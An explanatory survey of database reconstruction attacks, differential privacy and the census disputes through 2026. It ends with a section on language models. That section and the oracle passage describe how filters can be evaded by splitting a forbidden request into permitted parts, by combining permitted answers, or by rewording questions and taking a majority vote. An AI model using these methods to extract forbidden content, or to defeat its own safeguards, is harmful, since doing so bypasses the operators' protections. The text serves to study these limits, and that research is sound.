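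With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at most 400 results wrong. If a list had 401 mistakes, at least 201 would be of the same kind. The true count for those patients would differ from the list's count by at least 201, so no answer could be within 100 of both.

Whether 400 mistakes is a good result depends on how well the attacker could have done by guessing. If half the patients are positive, guessing "negative" for everybody gives 5,000 mistakes. If only 300 are positive, the same guess gives 300 mistakes, and he might learn nothing from the attack that he couldn't have guessed.

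Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, give a proof that uses the answers to only two queries, one about all the positive patients and one about all the negative patients. Any list that fits both answers is wrong about at most 4E people. The attacker doesn't know which two groups these are, so he has to ask about every group. They conclude that nobody can publish a "noisy table" that gives accurate answers to whatever people later calculate, so whoever releases the data has to choose which questions to answer well.

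Nobody could carry out this attack on a clinic of 10,000 patients, because there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible groups of patients. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version.

### Asking about random groups

In the practical version, the attacker chooses the group for each query by tossing a coin for every patient. He needs somewhat more queries than there are patients, and the errors have to be well below √n, which is 100 for this clinic.

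Suppose a list is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients. A random group includes about half of those 1,000. Some of the mistakes raise the list's count for the group and others lower it, but they rarely cancel exactly. Even if the list has 500 mistakes of each kind, its count will typically differ from the true count by about 16 (half the square root of 1,000). If the database's errors are never larger than 5, the list fits an answer only if its count is within 10 of the true count, which happens less than half the time. So each query has a better than even chance of ruling the list out.

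After 20,000 random queries, the chance that a particular list with 1,000 or more mistakes still fits every answer is less than 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so the chance that any such list still fits is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. So it is almost certain that every list that fits is right about more than 9,000 patients.

This doesn't work if the errors can be as large as 100. Suppose half the patients are positive, and consider a list that gets every patient wrong. For a random group, the list's count is typically only about 50 away from the true count, so the list would fit almost every answer, and asking about random groups couldn't distinguish it from the truth.

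The attacker also needs to find a list that fits the answers, since he can't try every list. Finding a solution made up of zeros and ones is hard in general, as with Tate's clinic, so Dinur and Nissim let each patient's result be any number between 0 and 1. Each answer then sets an upper and a lower limit on a sum of these numbers, and linear programming can find a solution in polynomial time. The attacker rounds each number to 0 or 1, so 0.8 becomes "positive" and 0.3 becomes "negative".

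It is harder to prove that the rounded list is nearly right. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the result that the list contains at most a constant times E² mistakes, which is a small share of n when E is far below √n.

| People in the database | √n | √n as a share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

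So errors that are small compared with a large database's totals can protect its records from this attack. Estimating a count from a random half of the records also produces errors of about √n.

A clinic could defend against reconstruction by choosing half of its patients at random, counting only those, and doubling the result. If every patient is equally likely to test positive or negative, an attacker can't expect to get more than about 75 per cent of the results right, because he has to guess for everybody outside the sample. But he might still learn the result of every patient in the sample. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues use this example to show that a defense can prevent reconstruction without preserving privacy.

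### Fewer queries and worse answers

Making a few answers wildly wrong does little to stop the attack, even though Dinur and Nissim assume that every error is below the limit. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar showed this in 2007 with a linear program that finds the list with the smallest total discrepancy over all the answers, rather than one that fits every answer. A few wild answers therefore have little effect on the result, just as the number with the smallest total distance from 10, 10, 10 and 90 is 10, although their average is 30.

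This attack uses sums with random weights instead of plain counts. It works if about 76 per cent of the answers have errors well below √n, however bad the rest are. A much slower method needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate. Exactly half isn't enough. A database could answer half of the queries truthfully and the other half as if every patient's result were reversed, and the attacker couldn't tell which half was true.

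*New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) replaced the random groups with n fixed ones and the linear program with a formula. For four patients, the attacker asks for four counts: all the patients, the first and second, the first and third, and the first and fourth. To find the second patient's result, he adds the first two counts and subtracts the other two. The other patients cancel out, leaving twice the second patient's result, which he then halves.

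The method works for any number of patients that is a power of two. The attacker asks for the count of all n patients and for the counts of n − 1 groups containing half of them each. To estimate a patient's result, he adds half of the answers, subtracts the rest, and multiplies by 2/n. (The first patient's formula is slightly different.)

Errors in the answers also distort the estimates, but each patient has a different pattern of pluses and minuses, so errors that badly distort one estimate have little effect on most of the others. If no answer is off by more than E, the squared errors in all the estimates except the first patient's add up to at most 4E². The attacker gets a patient wrong only if the estimate is off by at least a half, which adds at least a quarter to that sum. He therefore gets at most 16E² of these patients wrong, and possibly the first patient too. With 16,384 patients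 and errors of up to 5, he gets at most 401 wrong, which is under 3 per cent. The calculation takes about 230,000 additions and subtractions.

Dwork and Yekhanin also found an attack that reveals one person's data at a time, even when only slightly more than half of the answers are accurate. It uses weighted counts, such as three times Evans's result plus seven times Ford's, and the errors in the accurate answers must be very small compared with the largest weight. For example, if 60 per cent of the answers are within 10 of the truth, about 2,000 such queries reveal a chosen patient's result with a probability of at least three quarters, and repeating the attack raises the probability. The number of queries is the same for 10,000 patients as for ten million. The attack also works on published tables and synthetic datasets if enough of the answers calculated from them are accurate.

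### An attack on a commercial product

Diffix, a product of the startup Aircloak, let analysts send unlimited queries to a confidential database and added a small random error to each answer. Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to researchers who could break it. During the first contest, from December 2017 to May 2018, Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim tried a reconstruction attack.

Diffix gave repeated queries the same error, suppressed small counts, and added another layer of error for each condition in a query. These layers were the main obstacle for an attacker. Picking a random group by naming 40 clients would take 40 conditions, which would add too much error for the attack to work.

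Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, used a single condition to choose a nearly random group of clients. They multiplied each client's identification number by a prime, raised the product to a power such as 0.7, and selected the clients for whom a particular digit of the result met a test, such as being less than 5. They made 3,500 different groups by changing the prime, the power, the digit and the test.

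They targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers, which the contest rules allowed, and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. They attacked four ranges of clients, with 73, 110, 130 and 142 records. The errors in the answers had a standard deviation of 4, which for each range was less than half the square root of the number of records. The linear program correctly determined whether each of the 455 loans had that status.

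They then used simulations to find out how much the errors and the number of queries mattered. Each setting below is for 100 records.

| Queries | Standard deviation of the error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 4 | Above 95% |
| 2,050 | 4 | Above 99% |
| 2,550 | 5 | Just below 99% |
| 2,550 | 7 | Just below 95% |

Each linear program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop. In another simulation, the attacker wasn't assumed to know which identification numbers were in use. The attack found 11 of the 12 real clients in a range of 100 numbers, with no false positives.

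Aircloak confirmed that the attack had achieved the best possible score. It later reported that two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both problems. It fixed the one behind this attack by forbidding mathematical functions on columns that identify individual clients (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, 2020).

In a second contest in 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around this with a table of taxi rides. The latitude of each pick-up doesn't count as an identifying column, because many rides have a zero there, but its last four digits are practically random. They used those digits to choose the groups and worked out, with over 95 per cent accuracy, which passengers had paid in cash. By attacking one digit at a time, they also recovered about 90 per cent of the social security numbers in full. Aircloak responded by forbidding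 arithmetic inside rounding functions.

Both fixes make it harder to describe a random group, but the database still gives answers with small errors to any number of queries. An attacker who finds another way to describe such groups could run the same linear program again.

### The 2010 census

Before compiling its tables from the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere. It then published exact counts from the altered records, so the tables did not describe real neighborhoods exactly. The Bureau considered the altered records too revealing to publish, but it published more than 150 billion statistics calculated from them, many about single census blocks, some of which have only one resident.

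Census Bureau researchers tested whether they could reconstruct individual records from the tables (*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2025). They used 34 sets of tables containing about 5 billion independent statistics, or roughly 16 for each of the 309 million residents. For each area, a commercial solver searched for a list of people, with their sex, age, race and ethnicity, that matched all the counts.

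Some blocks are easy to solve by hand. One in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, listed in one table as white, in another as a man aged 25 to 29, and in a third as not Hispanic. For a block of 16 people in Alabama, the team needed a computer to show that only one list fits the tables.

Abowd and colleagues found that this is true of 70 per cent of all inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, when ages are sorted into 38 groups. For the whole country, any two lists that fit the tables differ on at most 20.1 per cent of the records. An attacker can calculate all this from the published tables, so he knows which blocks he has solved.

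They then compared the reconstructed records with people's actual census responses. The match rate was 46.6 per cent with exact ages and 91.9 per cent with the 38 age groups. Finally, they put names to the records. They linked each person on a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to a reconstructed record on the same block, then checked whether that record gave the right race and ethnicity.

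| Source of the names | People linked | Race and ethnicity correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data from around 2010 | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% |
| The census's own records | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% |

The census's own records stand in for the best list an attacker could have. This is more realistic than it may seem. In *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack*, the blogger Ted points out that an attacker needs good data only about his targets, and that an employer already has it for its staff.

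### How much of the match was luck?

The Bureau had presented earlier versions of these results to justify adding noise to the 2020 census. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared the results with random guessing. They created 10,000 simulated blocks with realistic sizes and ages, drew 10,000 random combinations of age and sex, and looked for each combination in each block. They found a match 52.6 per cent of the time. Guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8 per cent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 per cent, not far below the 46.48 per cent the Bureau had reported for its reconstruction.

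They also noted that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks, where a lucky match is more likely, than in small ones, where reconstruction should work best. In an earlier Bureau experiment, swapping half of all households had lowered the match rate only from 44.6 to 42.7 per cent, which they took as another sign that most matches were due to chance.

Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper's method counts too many matches. If a block has one woman aged 40 and ten guesses are "woman, 40", their method counts all ten as correct. The Bureau's method removes each real person once a record has matched her, so it would count only one. The newer results also weaken the argument from swapping. When the researchers swapped half of all households, agreement on exact age fell to 32.7 per cent, from 46.8 per cent when they swapped 5 per cent. For blocks with fewer than ten people,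 the reconstruction agrees with the responses on 74.0 per cent of people by age group, the same rate as the Bureau's own altered records, so the mistakes in those blocks come from the swapping, not the reconstruction.

But the critics are largely right about the national totals, as Abowd and colleagues accept. With the commercial data, guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block is correct for 45.9 per cent of the people linked, compared with 41.2 per cent for the reconstruction. Paul Francis, the lead author of a paper describing Diffix, had made a similar comparison in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). He called his guessing method a "simple inference non-attack", because census data are supposed to allow such inferences.

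The main reply is that the averages hide the people most at risk. Guessing that a resident of a nearly all-white county is white doesn't reveal anything about her census form, since anybody could make the same guess if she had never filled it in. The test is whether an attacker can find out something that he couldn't have learned without her response. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination on their block, who are the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block has only one possible list. There are about 3.4 million of them. These are the shares correct with the best list of names:

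| Method | Everyone linked | People who differ from their neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the most common combination on the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

Swapping did protect some of them, since the attacker could link only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million. But he was right about 2.3 million of those, which is more than chance can explain.

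Muralidhar (2022) had raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the tables and each assigns different identities. This is a serious problem for reconstructing exact ages, which can often vary within an age group. It doesn't apply to the 97 million people in blocks where only one list of age groups, races and ethnicities fits the tables.

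The two sides also disagree about how much harm the attack could do. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that census data aren't very sensitive, and that nobody would go to so much trouble for facts available in voter and property records. Abowd and colleagues answer that a similar attack on other tables might reveal that a couple is of the same sex or that a child is adopted. Their experiment didn't reconstruct households, though, so it doesn't show how accurate that attack would be.

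### Limiting the number and accuracy of answers together

Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues quote a rule from a textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, which says that overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy. For the clinic with 10,000 patients, the numbers look like this:

| Groups the attacker asks about | Largest error | Patients he gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
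| Every possible group | 100 | At most 400 |
| 20,000 random groups | 5 | Almost certainly fewer than 1,000 |
| 20,000 random groups | 100 | Possibly all of them |

Errors of 100 can protect the clinic against 20,000 random queries, but not against all possible queries. Answering an unlimited number of queries requires errors so large that the answers are of little use. An operator who gives exact answers may have to stop after one, since two exact totals were enough to reveal the engineering professor's pay. Operators therefore have to set the number of queries and the size of the errors together, which is the purpose of the privacy budget in differential privacy.

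Like an auditor's log, the limit on the number of queries has to cover all users together, and published tables count toward it. An earlier version of the census experiment left out two of the 34 sets of tables and found a unique list for 82.9 million people. Adding those two sets raised the number by 14.3 million.

The error needed to protect the data also depends on the queries. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues point out that some types, such as counts of everybody below a given age, can safely have errors well below √n. The attacks need groups varied enough to distinguish many different lists. An operator who allows only a few simple types of query can therefore give more accurate answers, unless users can construct random groups from those queries, as the researchers did with Diffix.

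### An oracle that is sometimes wrong

Like trackers, these attacks apply directly to an oracle AI only if people ask it for counts from a fixed set of records. Averaging applies more widely, although extending it to an oracle is an inference. Suppose an oracle answers yes-or-no questions and deliberately gives a wrong reply at random one time in ten, so that nobody can fully trust a dangerous answer. An asker needs 20 correct replies to identify one item in a list of a million. If he asks each question nine times in different words and takes the majority reply, he has about a 98 per cent chance of getting all 20 right, using 180 questions in all. Meanwhile, someone who asks an ordinary question once has a 10 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer.

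The calculation assumes that the oracle makes a new random choice for each wording of a question. If it recognized every rewording as the same question and repeated its first reply, the asker would have to work out a set of different questions whose answers overlap.

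## What does differential privacy promise, and what does it give up?

Differential privacy promises each person that a database's answers would be almost equally likely if that person's record were missing. It doesn't promise that nobody will learn anything about the person. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful database can promise that.

### Why a stronger promise fails

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) shows why this fails, using the example of Terry Gross, a radio presenter. Suppose her exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Gross is two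 inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and subtract two inches to get her height, even if she isn't in the database. Without the database, the remark would have told them very little.

The general proof works for almost any secret and any database whose answers the user can't predict. It imagines a helper who knows the data and gives the user a hint. Suppose the database will answer four yes-or-no questions, and the secret is also four bits long:

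| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Answers the database will give | 1 0 1 1 |
| Secret | 0 1 1 0 |
| Hint | 1 1 0 1 |

The hint has a 1 wherever the first two lines differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If the answers are equally likely to be any four bits, so is the hint, whatever the secret is, and a user can't learn anything about the secret from the hint alone. But a user who has the hint and then gets the four answers can compare them to recover the secret. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad, and here the database's answers are the key.

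Real answers are partly predictable, so the helper first condenses them into a shorter, nearly random string. This can hide a 20-bit secret, enough to name one person in a million, if the most likely full set of answers has a probability of about 1 in 2⁸⁰ or less. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent the attack either, because the helper can include error-correcting information in the hint that lets the user recover the same key from slightly wrong answers.

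Dwork and Naor accept that such a helper is arguably contrived. They conclude that the obstacle is usefulness, not that protecting data is pointless. Encryption can hide a message from everyone who lacks the key, but a database's honest user and its attacker may be the same person, so the operator can't give a key to the user and withhold it from the attacker.

### The definition

Gross's secret would have come out whether or not the database included her. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* therefore proposed measuring how much taking part in a database increases a person's risk.

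Let K be a method of answering that makes some random choices. K gives ε-differential privacy if the following holds for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that are identical except that one contains an extra person, and for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Here exp(ε) is 2.718… raised to the power ε. The formula holds with the two datasets in either order, so adding or removing one person can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most this factor.

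Dwork and Naor imagine an insurer that consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the insurer would turn her down if her record were left out.

| ε | exp(ε) | Highest chance of rejection with her record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 40% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 100% |

She has almost no reason to stay out of the database if ε is small, but at an ε of 10 the guarantee rules out nothing in this example. The definition does not set ε, so the operator has to choose it.

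The probabilistic auditor of Kenthapadi and colleagues also limits a ratio of probabilities, but it compares a user's beliefs before and after an answer, so the operator has to assume what the user believed beforehand. Differential privacy needs no such assumption because it compares two datasets.

### Adding the right amount of noise

The standard way to achieve differential privacy for numerical answers comes from a 2006 paper, later expanded as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016). The database calculates the true answer and adds random noise. The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the answer. For a count, the sensitivity is 1.

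The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error of size x is proportional to exp(−x/b). The operator sets the scale b to the sensitivity divided by ε. The average error is b, and about 95 per cent of errors are smaller than 3b.

The employer in the earlier example compared the number of staff with a medical condition on two dates and got 417 and 418. Now suppose the database adds noise of scale 10 and the second answer is 425. That is 8 away from 417 and 7 away from 418, so this answer is exp(0.1), or 1.105, times as likely if the new employee has the condition. No output can give a larger ratio, because the two distances never differ by more than 1. If the employer thought the chances were even, the answer can't make him more than 52.5 per cent sure that the new employee has the condition. The first answer doesn't help him, because it doesn't cover the new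 employee.

Totals need more noise than counts. If no engineering professor can earn more than $200,000, one person can change the department's total by up to that much, so with an ε of 1 the average error is $200,000. That makes a total of $610,000 useless. But the noise stays the same for larger groups, and in a university payroll of $400 million the average error would be only 0.05 per cent. The operator has to set an upper limit on the salaries used in the calculation, or reduce larger ones to a limit, because otherwise one person could change the total by any amount.

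### The privacy budget

Every answer uses up some privacy. If one answer satisfies the definition with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂, because the factors multiply. This rule is called composition. The operator can therefore fix a total, the privacy budget, and divide it among the queries. With a total ε of 1, counts get the following noise:

| Number of counts | ε for each | Noise scale | 95% of errors are below |
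|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The clinic with 10,000 patients could release ten counts that were accurate enough for most purposes. If it released a hundred, they would be useful only for large groups. Ten thousand counts would be worthless, since the typical error would be as large as the number of patients.

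A relaxed version of the definition allows a tiny probability, δ, that the privacy loss exceeds the limit. Roth (2011) notes in *The Sparse Vector Technique* that the total privacy loss from k queries then grows in proportion to the square root of k instead of k. With δ at one in a million, the standard formula gives 10,000 counts a noise scale of about 545, which is about 5 per cent of the number of patients at the clinic.

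Once the budget runs out, the system has to refuse every new query about those records. Users can still reuse old answers freely, because calculations on them reveal nothing new about the data. The operator can't safely refill the budget every January, because after ten years with an ε of 1 a year, patients whose records were in the database throughout would have a total ε of 10.

The refusals reveal nothing new about the data, because the system decides by adding up the privacy losses assigned to earlier queries, which don't depend on the data. This makes it a simulatable auditor whose log is a single number. It also avoids the hard computations of exact auditing, as long as the operator knows each query's sensitivity. But it assumes the worst case for every query, so two counts that would be safe together use as much of the privacy budget as two that would expose somebody.

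The budget also deals with three problems that defeated the earlier methods:

- **Adaptive questions.** A user can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Whatever he has seen, the next answer can change the odds by at most its own factor, so careful planning can't take him past the total.
- **Collusion.** If all users share one budget, those who pool their answers hold only what the guarantee already covers. If ten users each have their own budget of 1, together they can reach 10.
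- **Side knowledge.** The definition covers every pair of datasets, so it holds even against someone who knows every record but one. Suppose a user knows every patient's result except Tate's, and thinks Tate is equally likely to be positive or negative. An exact count would settle the question. With a total ε of 1, no set of noisy counts can make him more than 73 per cent sure.

### Paying only for some answers

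Sometimes an analyst expects nearly all her queries to have uninteresting answers. Suppose a drug regulator keeps a register of patients and asks, for one drug and symptom after another, whether more than 500 patients have reported that symptom. Under the sparse vector technique, only "above" answers use up the privacy budget, so the database can answer "below" any number of times.

Wang, in *Lecture 4 SVT, Linear Query Release (Part II) and Private Selection*, gives the algorithm for a single alarm:

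1. The database adds noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold, once, and keeps the result secret.
2. For each query, it adds fresh noise of scale 4/ε to the true count.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy threshold, it replies "below" and waits for the next query.
4. Otherwise it replies "above" and stops.

Each run uses ε of the privacy budget, no matter how many "below" replies precede the alarm. An operator who wants to allow five alarms can run the algorithm five times, using 5ε in total.

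The "below" replies together use only ε/2 of the privacy budget because they all depend on one comparison, between the secret threshold and the highest noisy count so far. Removing one patient changes that count by at most 1. If the threshold were lower by the same amount, all of these replies would still be "below" after the removal. With noise of scale 2/ε, the lower threshold is almost as likely, within a factor of exp(ε/2). The final "above" adds another factor of exp(ε/2). *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof along the same lines.

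The noise on the threshold is essential. If the database compared exact counts with a known threshold of 500, a user could add people to a group one at a time until the reply changed from "below" to "above". He would then know that the last person he added had reported the symptom.

According to *A program logic for union bounds* (2016), the error grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, whereas releasing every noisy count makes it grow linearly. The table shows how far a count has to be from the threshold for the replies to be reliable, with a total ε of 1 and a 95 per cent chance that no reply is wrong by more than this margin:

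| Queries | Margin with sparse vector | Margin if the database releases every noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85 | 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 16.8 million |

A count within the margin can set off a false alarm and end the run early, so the method suits data with few counts near the threshold.

Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, also describe how the technique can make a privacy budget cover more queries. When a new query arrives, the database estimates the answer from the answers it has already released, then uses sparse vector to test whether the estimate is badly wrong. If it isn't, the user gets the estimate, so only queries with badly wrong estimates use up the budget.

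*Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) reports that most of the many proposed variants of this technique turned out not to be differentially private. One tempting mistake is to release the noisy count that exceeded the secret threshold. This gives the user an upper limit on the threshold, but the privacy proof works only if the threshold could have been slightly different.

This is the database method most similar to a question screen that nearly always responds "nothing to report", although the comparison is an inference. A system using it can give that reply any number of times, but only if it caps the number of alarms and tolerates mistakes near the threshold.

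### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't protect facts about groups. Suppose Mallory learns from a differentially private hospital database that 30 per cent of smokers develop lung cancer. She knows that Carl smokes, so she now thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of getting it. She would have learned much the same if Carl's record weren't in the database, so this doesn't violate the guarantee. Researchers who study disease want this kind of result.

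Differential privacy also gives little protection to a secret that many records share. For a group of c people, the factor in the definition becomes exp(cε). With an ε of 1, that is about 55 for a family of four and more than 10^434 for a thousand people. A company that wants to hide that it pays women less than men gets no protection. Dwork and Naor say that this is intentional, since a statistical database is meant to reveal facts about large groups.

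Differential privacy also gives up exact answers. The noisy totals for men and for women usually don't add up to the noisy total for everyone, and the noise can be larger than the count for a small group. Operators who need an exact figure for legal reasons have to publish it without the privacy guarantee.

The system also has to stop answering eventually, and somebody has to decide who may use the privacy budget before then. A careless analyst could use it up in an afternoon. One solution is to use the entire budget on a fixed set of published tables, which anyone can then consult indefinitely. The US Census Bureau did this for the 2020 census.

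### The 2020 census

The Census Bureau had used differential privacy since 2008 for OnTheMap, a public tool that shows where people live and work. Its chief scientist, John Abowd, led the switch to the method for the 2020 census after the Bureau experimented with reconstructing the 2010 records. According to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), officials made the change because computers had become faster and voter lists and commercial data were more widely available.

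The Bureau added no noise to the state populations, which determine each state's seats in Congress, but it did add noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts. Early tests alarmed many data users, who feared that the figures would be unusable.

Some of the errors came from correcting the noisy figures, not from the noise itself. A block with no residents might get a noisy count of −2, which the Bureau had to replace with a number that wasn't negative. If the noise had a scale of 2 and the Bureau replaced every negative count with zero, empty blocks would have one resident each on average. Because the state total was fixed, other blocks would have to lose as many people as the empty blocks gained. The Bureau's real procedure was more complicated, but it had the same problem.

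The Bureau tested different budgets on the 2010 data and published the results so that users could compare them with the original tables. An early version had a total ε of 4.5, and one from April 2021 had 12.2. After more complaints about accuracy, a committee of Bureau officials settled on 19.61 in June 2021, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Among other things, they aimed to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area with at least 500 people within five percentage points of the census count at least 95 per cent of the time.

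The officials therefore started from the accuracy that users needed and chose a budget that would deliver it. With an ε of 17.14, exp(ε) is about 28 million, so the formal guarantee rules out very little. The guarantee only sets an upper limit, and a real attacker might learn far less, but the evidence for that has to come from testing attacks.

Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method. The judges refused to stop the Census Bureau, Alabama later dropped the case, and states drew their districts with the noisy figures. Steven Ruggles, once one of the method's most outspoken critics, told Talking Points Memo that after years of tests he was satisfied that the noise was too small to compromise the data (*How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*).

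### The ban on noise

The dispute returned in August 2025, when the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, published a report claiming that differential privacy had skewed representation toward Democrats. Senator Jim Banks made a similar claim in October. The method can't have changed how many seats each state received, because the Bureau didn't add noise to the state totals. Ruggles also thinks the noise in the local figures was too small to matter for drawing districts.

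On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, both of which it oversees. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), never mentions differential privacy. The order directs both agencies to prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) and to suppress figures only as a last resort.

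According to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026), Bureau officials said in August that they interpret the ban as covering differential privacy, the household swapping the Bureau had used since 1990, and most synthetic data. It still permits random subsampling and rounding up or down at random.

The officials argued that noise changes published statistics in ways that are hard to explain, and that the order puts accuracy first. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters consider the older methods more transparent. They have a point, because a range such as "10 to 20" is true and a noisy count usually isn't. But the Bureau had to keep the details of swapping secret, whereas it can publish how much noise differential privacy adds without weakening the protection. Users can then calculate how far off a figure is likely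 to be.

Coarsening can also fail to protect anybody. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, which other researchers cosigned, gives an example with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau may not reveal how many people any single business employs, so it publishes only totals that cover two. Here are five such totals, with invented figures:

| Published total | Employees |
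|---|---|
| Both businesses in North Bend | 50 |
| Both businesses in South Bend | 40 |
| Both breweries | 65 |
| Both bottling companies | 25 |
| The two publicly owned businesses (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 55 |

Adding the first and last totals and subtracting the fourth gives 80, twice the number of people North Bend's brewery employs. The brewery therefore employs 40 people, and the other three figures can be worked out from that.

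The matrix test detects this kind of leak, so an auditor using it would have withheld the last total. The Bureau could run such checks on its coarsened tables and suppress whatever fails. That is manageable for a few business totals, but for a census with billions of statistics about facts such as race and age group, the Bureau would face the hard problems of exact auditing, and withholding enough figures to be safe could remove much of the detail. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials conceded the order will make it impossible to publish some data.

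The first effects appeared within two months. On August 4 the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its yearly survey of incomes, commuting, schooling and other subjects. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the Bureau published them at the end of October, six weeks late, and that the next set, normally due in December, had no release date.

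The effect on the 2030 census could be greater, because the Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again. Officials pointed out that the last redistricting data without noise came from 1980. The 1980 data had less detail on race, no figures for people of voting age, and block-level data for only some areas. Abowd expects most political mapmakers would find coarsened data unusable.

The ban is also part of a wider dispute over the census. WVIA's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference in census data* (2026) reports that in September the administration proposed to stop using the census to collect data on race and ethnicity, and to leave some noncitizens out of the count that determines seats in Congress. According to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked planning documents cite the noise ban as a reason to drop the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

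Congress could intervene. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump could veto a bill that only overturned the order, but a condition in a larger spending bill would be harder for him to reject, as the census consultant Terri Ann Lowenthal explains in Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover*. The next president could also revoke the order, but will take office in January 2029, less than 15 months before the 2030 census. By then the Bureau would have spent years designing its tables without noise.

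## Do the same limits apply to language models?

Some of the same limits apply to language models, because people can also remember and combine the models' answers. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies, and one that only answers questions is the closest existing thing to an oracle AI. Developers usually add filters that check the question, the answer or both, and return a refusal if they find anything forbidden.

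Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem. Some filters look for particular words, and others judge meaning. Filters that judge meaning can't always be right if the answers include computer programs, and the same limit applies to an oracle's question screen. Like memoryless controls, both types can approve every part of something they would refuse as a whole. The paper compares this to an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots together poison a person, though each robot's action seems innocent to it.

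The user also has to know how the parts fit together. A user can assemble any forbidden text from single letters, which every useful filter permits, but only if they already know the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the risk has to be assessed case by case.

An operator could avoid the problem by permitting only a fixed list of questions and answers and checking every combination in advance. But there are about 75 million ways to choose five answers from a list of 100, and the paper concedes that such checks could require an unreasonable amount of resources. It recommends borrowing methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and giving trusted users more access.

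### Learning a forbidden answer

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish two types of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden text, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to learn something forbidden, and can do so from answers that are each permitted. Safety tests that only count forbidden texts miss inferential attacks. In their experiments, combining permitted answers revealed more forbidden knowledge than trying to force out a forbidden answer.

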